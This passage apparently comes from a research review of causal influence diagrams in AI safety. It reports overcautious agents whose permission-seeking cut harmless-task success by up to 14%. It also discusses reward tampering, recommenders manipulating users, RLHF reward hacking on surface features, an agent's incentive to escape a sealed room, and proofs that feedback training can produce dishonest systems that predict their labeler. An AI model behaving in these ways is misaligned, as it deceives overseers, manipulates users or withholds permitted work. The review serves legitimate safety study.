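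The mouse has to learn of a change before it settles on a policy. An experimenter can arrange this by changing the ice in every trial until the mouse has adapted. If the experimenter instead changed the ice in a single trial afterward, the mouse would have no chance to adjust, and the trial would show only where it ends up. With enough experiments and certain assumptions, one algorithm can draw the graph of rules, and another can use that graph to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals they serve.

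The same approach could help settle whether a system influences something on purpose. In the mobile game, developers could retrain the matching program in a simulation where players ignore their rankings when they buy weapons. If the program chose different opponents there, its influence on rankings was probably helping it sell weapons. If it chose the same ones, the changes in rankings were more likely a side effect.

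What counts as an agent under this definition depends on whether the analyst includes the process that created the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, the training process that produced a policy is an agent, though the policy itself usually isn't once it stops learning. Kenton and colleagues consider this dependence an insight, because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

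The test also applies to the recommender that looks up its estimates and picks the larger. If angry users began to click less, the lookup part would keep provoking them until something updated the estimates, but the whole learner would adapt. This favors drawing the whole learner as the agent, with clicks as its utility. Carey cautions that the approach still depends on which variables the analyst treats as rules and which as ordinary variables. The learned estimates could plausibly be either, because they are numbers in the computer's memory and also determine what the recommender does.

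## The research programme from 2019 to 2026

The researchers compared alignment proposals in 2019. By 2022, when the causal test for agents appeared, they were turning to individual concepts, such as agency and deception.

Their programme began in 2019 with three papers. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues set out the theory for one agent making one decision. The June comparison then applied that theory to alignment proposals. Everitt and Marcus Hutter examined reward tampering in a preprint, which they and two others revised heavily for the 2021 paper. Carey recalls talking with Everitt in 2019 at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford about whether Pearl's causal models might help with AI safety. By 2021, Lewis Hammond, James Fox and Eric Langlois had joined the group, which had a website for its papers and software.

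### Why the incentives changed names

Under the first theory, an agent could have an "intervention incentive" on an outcome it would value but could not cause, such as a chess opponent's immediate resignation. Carey and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the companion term, "observation incentive," had the same fault. A pilot had an observation incentive on the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair.

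The 2020 paper replaced both terms with ones that depend on what the agent can do. In its main example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. Illness keeps some students away, so the lecturer would gain by controlling it, and the old definition counts this as an incentive. But the decision can affect attendance and not who falls ill, so under the new definition the lecturer has a "control incentive" on attendance but not on illness.

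The researchers added the word "instrumental" in 2021 to exclude side effects, and restored the names decision analysts had long used for the two older concepts.

| Question about a variable | Earlier name | Name since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Would the agent gain if it could set the variable at will? | intervention incentive (2019) | value of control |
| Can the agent change its utility by influencing the variable through its decision? | control incentive (2020) | instrumental control incentive |
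| Would the agent gain by observing the variable before it decides? | observation incentive (2019) | value of information |
| Does every optimal policy react to some change in the variable? | response incentive (2020) | response incentive |

The change left intact the June comparison, which had already treated "incentive" and "ability" separately. If a graph with a single decision admits both the old incentive and the ability to act on it, it also admits an instrumental control incentive.

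### Software and games

The group also wrote PyCID, a Python library for building the diagrams. It can calculate optimal policies and Nash equilibria, and run the graphical tests for each kind of incentive.

Some of the group worked on games with several agents. Game theorists usually draw such a game as a tree with a branch for every possible sequence of events, which can be exponentially larger than a multi-agent CID. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a store that knows its stock level and charges either full or half price. A customer sees the price, knows how much he wants the product, and decides whether to buy. He might threaten to buy only at half price, but the threat is empty if he really wants the product, because he then does best to pay full price.

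In the multi-agent CID, no arrow leads from the stock level to the customer's payoff, so an analyst can solve the customer's decision first, as a smaller game, and find that the customer won't carry out the threat. In the game tree, the customer's ignorance of the stock level links several branches, so they contain no separate smaller game, and the usual method for ruling out empty threats doesn't work. The researchers hoped to build the missing theory of incentives for several agents on this foundation.

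Other researchers adopted the diagrams early. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter used them to study whether an "unambitious" agent confined to a sealed room would have an incentive to break out. Another group used them to explain reward learning that an agent can't steer, and a third used them to design agents that are indifferent to human intervention.

### From whole proposals to single concepts

The 2019 comparison relied on ideas it did not define formally, such as what makes part of a system an agent and when an agent's influence on people amounts to deception. Later papers defined agency, deception and intention separately. The 2023 work on shutdown compared several algorithms, but only on one problem.

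At the end of his thesis, Carey assesses this work against three goals. The first was to make questions of AI safety clearer and more precise, and he considers this a success. His best example is the paper on path-specific objectives, which showed that worries about users' preferences and about training data have the same form, and so do several fixes that were invented separately. The second goal was to make further theory possible, and he cites later work on deception and on unfair decisions.

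Carey calls the third goal, applying the research to the design of safe AI, a partial success. One study turned instrumental control incentives into a behavioral test and applied it to large language models. Path-specific objectives slowed changes in users' preferences, but only in a toy recommender. Other researchers have proposed using incentive concepts to measure manipulation or to audit AI systems for safety. But Carey finds few attempts to turn the theory into practical specifications, and says nobody knows yet how well they will work. He is judging his own research, so this admission is stronger evidence than his favorable verdict on clarity.

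The theory is hard to apply partly because designers need a lot of information first. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, they need either the recommender's own causal model of the manipulation or data on how users' preferences would develop without the manipulation. Most leading AI systems do not use explicit causal models, and data about users can be expensive. The safer system may also perform worse than the original, which gives a company a reason not to adopt it.

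This is the background to Carey's advice to researchers to start from a safety problem instead of developing a tool and then looking for a use. His thesis contains both kinds of work. One part starts from the problem of shutting a system down safely, and another seeks a complete graphical test for whether an observation is useful to an agent that makes several decisions. He describes that test as "at least mildly relevant" to causal approaches to AI safety, and the general problem remains unsolved.

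### Whether capable agents must learn causal models

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. The result is relevant to designers because their task would be easier if capable AI systems already contained the causal models designers need.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. The wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind." If the system has learned only that low readings go with calm days, it will report calm weather. To adapt when it learns of the fault, it must know that wind moves the gauge and not the reverse, and then estimate the wind from the other measurements.

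Carey sees three obstacles to using this result. Real systems can't adapt to every possible change, so they may lack a complete causal model. Any causal model they do learn may be spread over millions of numerical weights, where designers can't easily read or change it. The theorem also covers only the effects of interventions, which aren't enough to measure how strong an incentive is.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second obstacle. It shows how to recover a predictive model from an agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. The method is to repeatedly offer the agent two incompatible goals, either of which counts as success, and observe which one it pursues.

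Suppose a robot's push opens a stuck door 30% of the time. The robot is told to push the door ten times and to achieve either "it opens at most *k* times" or "it opens more than *k* times." Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. A capable robot chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is 2 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 3. These choices show that it expects the door to open about three times in ten.

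Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate recovered from the agent. If the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an event has a probability of one half and an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.1 when the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, and at most 0.01 when it can handle goals with 10,001 steps. An agent that often fails can therefore still contain an accurate model if it can pursue long goals.

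The bound is less informative about rare events. An error of 0.01 is small compared with a probability of one half but large compared with a probability of one in a thousand, so the agent may know little about an unlikely accident. The proof also assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment. A recommender never sees its users' opinions directly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it has an accurate model of them.

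A second theorem concerns myopic agents, which care only about the immediate result of an action. Even if such an agent acts perfectly, its choices don't determine any useful bound on the probabilities. This may be a drawback of designs such as MONA, because designers may be unable to learn from the agent's choices how it expects its actions to change the world.

### New uses of the diagrams in 2025 and 2026

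In the 2019 comparison, researchers drew the diagrams to analyze an AI system from outside. In July 2025, *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* had language models draw diagrams of their own tasks. The model builds a diagram with PyCID before it acts, and a program checks the diagram for loops and disconnected parts. The model then receives the diagram as text, identifies the node for its current step, and considers what each action might cause. It can revise the diagram as it learns more.

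The researchers tested this on 4,050 cases in which a coding agent had to deal with harmful code. The figures are the percentages of cases in which each agent refused.

| Language model | Basic prompt | Prompt with safety instructions | Prompt with a diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 31% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 26% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 42% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 22% | 35% |

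Even with a diagram, the agents went ahead in about half or more of the cases. In a separate test on mobile phones, the method reduced success on harmless tasks by up to 14%, mainly because agents asked for permission before reading text messages. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently. The program checks only the diagram's form, so a diagram that leaves out a harmful consequence can still pass. Here the diagram is an aid to reasoning, and the experiment doesn't depend on the theorems about incentives.

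Other researchers have extended the formalism itself. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) want to model economies and computer systems made of many parts. Their models can leave some inputs open, so an analyst can join one model to another. For example, a consumer decides how much to spend this year and next year. Savings are the only link between the two years, so an analyst can work out the best plan for next year at each level of savings, then use the answer to solve this year's decision.

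Benthall and Lujan's framework can also represent an agent with limited memory, which has to choose what to remember and is penalized for remembering. This may help model limited reasoning ability, which the 2019 graphs barely represent. But the framework so far covers only one agent, so it can't yet represent debate or CIRL as a game between two players.

Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, asks which variables an agent's utility should depend on. Suppose a doctor is considering an antibiotic, which may relieve a patient's symptoms or cause an adverse reaction. A risk factor makes the reaction more likely. Given whether the symptoms improve and whether the reaction occurs, the risk factor makes no further difference to the value of giving the drug. Vassend generalises this into a rule and uses it in an algorithm that constructs influence diagrams. The rule works only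 if the graph includes every shared effect of its variables. If the drug also interacts badly with orange juice, a graph that omits the interaction would wrongly treat the value of each as independent of the other.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, cites the diagrams but does not build on them. Su calls this kind of analysis "descriptive" because it identifies the incentives a system already has, and instead designs incentives for personal AI agents that work for months, such as giving an agent more computing power or wider permissions after people have verified its work. Su overstates the contrast, since path-specific objectives and counterfactual oracles are also attempts to change a system's incentives.

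### The missing update to the 2019 comparison

Searches of a large preprint archive found no updated version of the 2019 comparison that covers current training methods. One may exist elsewhere, but the closest work they found from 2026 examines individual problems.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws one causal graph of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of reward modeling that developers use to train language models. In the graph, a model's response affects surface features such as length and confident tone, and these raise the estimated reward. No path leads from the response to what people prefer. The graph therefore describes a complete failure, in which improving the response can't help anyone, and it can't be used to compare that failure with successful training.

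Friedl and colleagues analyse training on feedback more fully. They ask how developers can get a system to report what it believes about things the developers can't check. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if the system itself considers it the most probable answer. An honest answer can be false, since the system may be mistaken. But under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable and informed system is truthful exactly when it is honest, so rewarding true answers might seem a good way to teach honesty.

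In one example, a system judges whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer marks its answers. Suppose the training code is simple enough that she never makes a mistake. A system that reports its own beliefs and one that predicts what she would say can then both get a perfect score. They differ only on code with a bug too subtle for her to notice, which the first system calls faulty and the second calls correct.

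Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this situation:

- If the engineer makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally under all conditions predicts her judgments and is therefore dishonest.
- If she makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either system, unless the method has some way to favor the honest one.

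A causal influence diagram of the training is the same for both systems because it shows the score that developers use but not the goals that the systems have learned. Those goals differ but happen to earn the same score on the training code, so more examples of the same kind wouldn't separate the two systems. Developers would need harder examples that the engineer can still judge correctly, or a way to examine more than a system's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using tools for interpreting a system's internal workings, but they don't offer a solution.

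The second result doesn't show how often training would produce the dishonest system. It also assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which may not be true of a very advanced system. Within those limits, the result also applies to predictors without goals, such as the proposed Scientist AI. Reward modeling, approval and debate all rely on human judgments too, so the same problem could affect them, but Friedl and colleagues don't compare how vulnerable each proposal would be to it.
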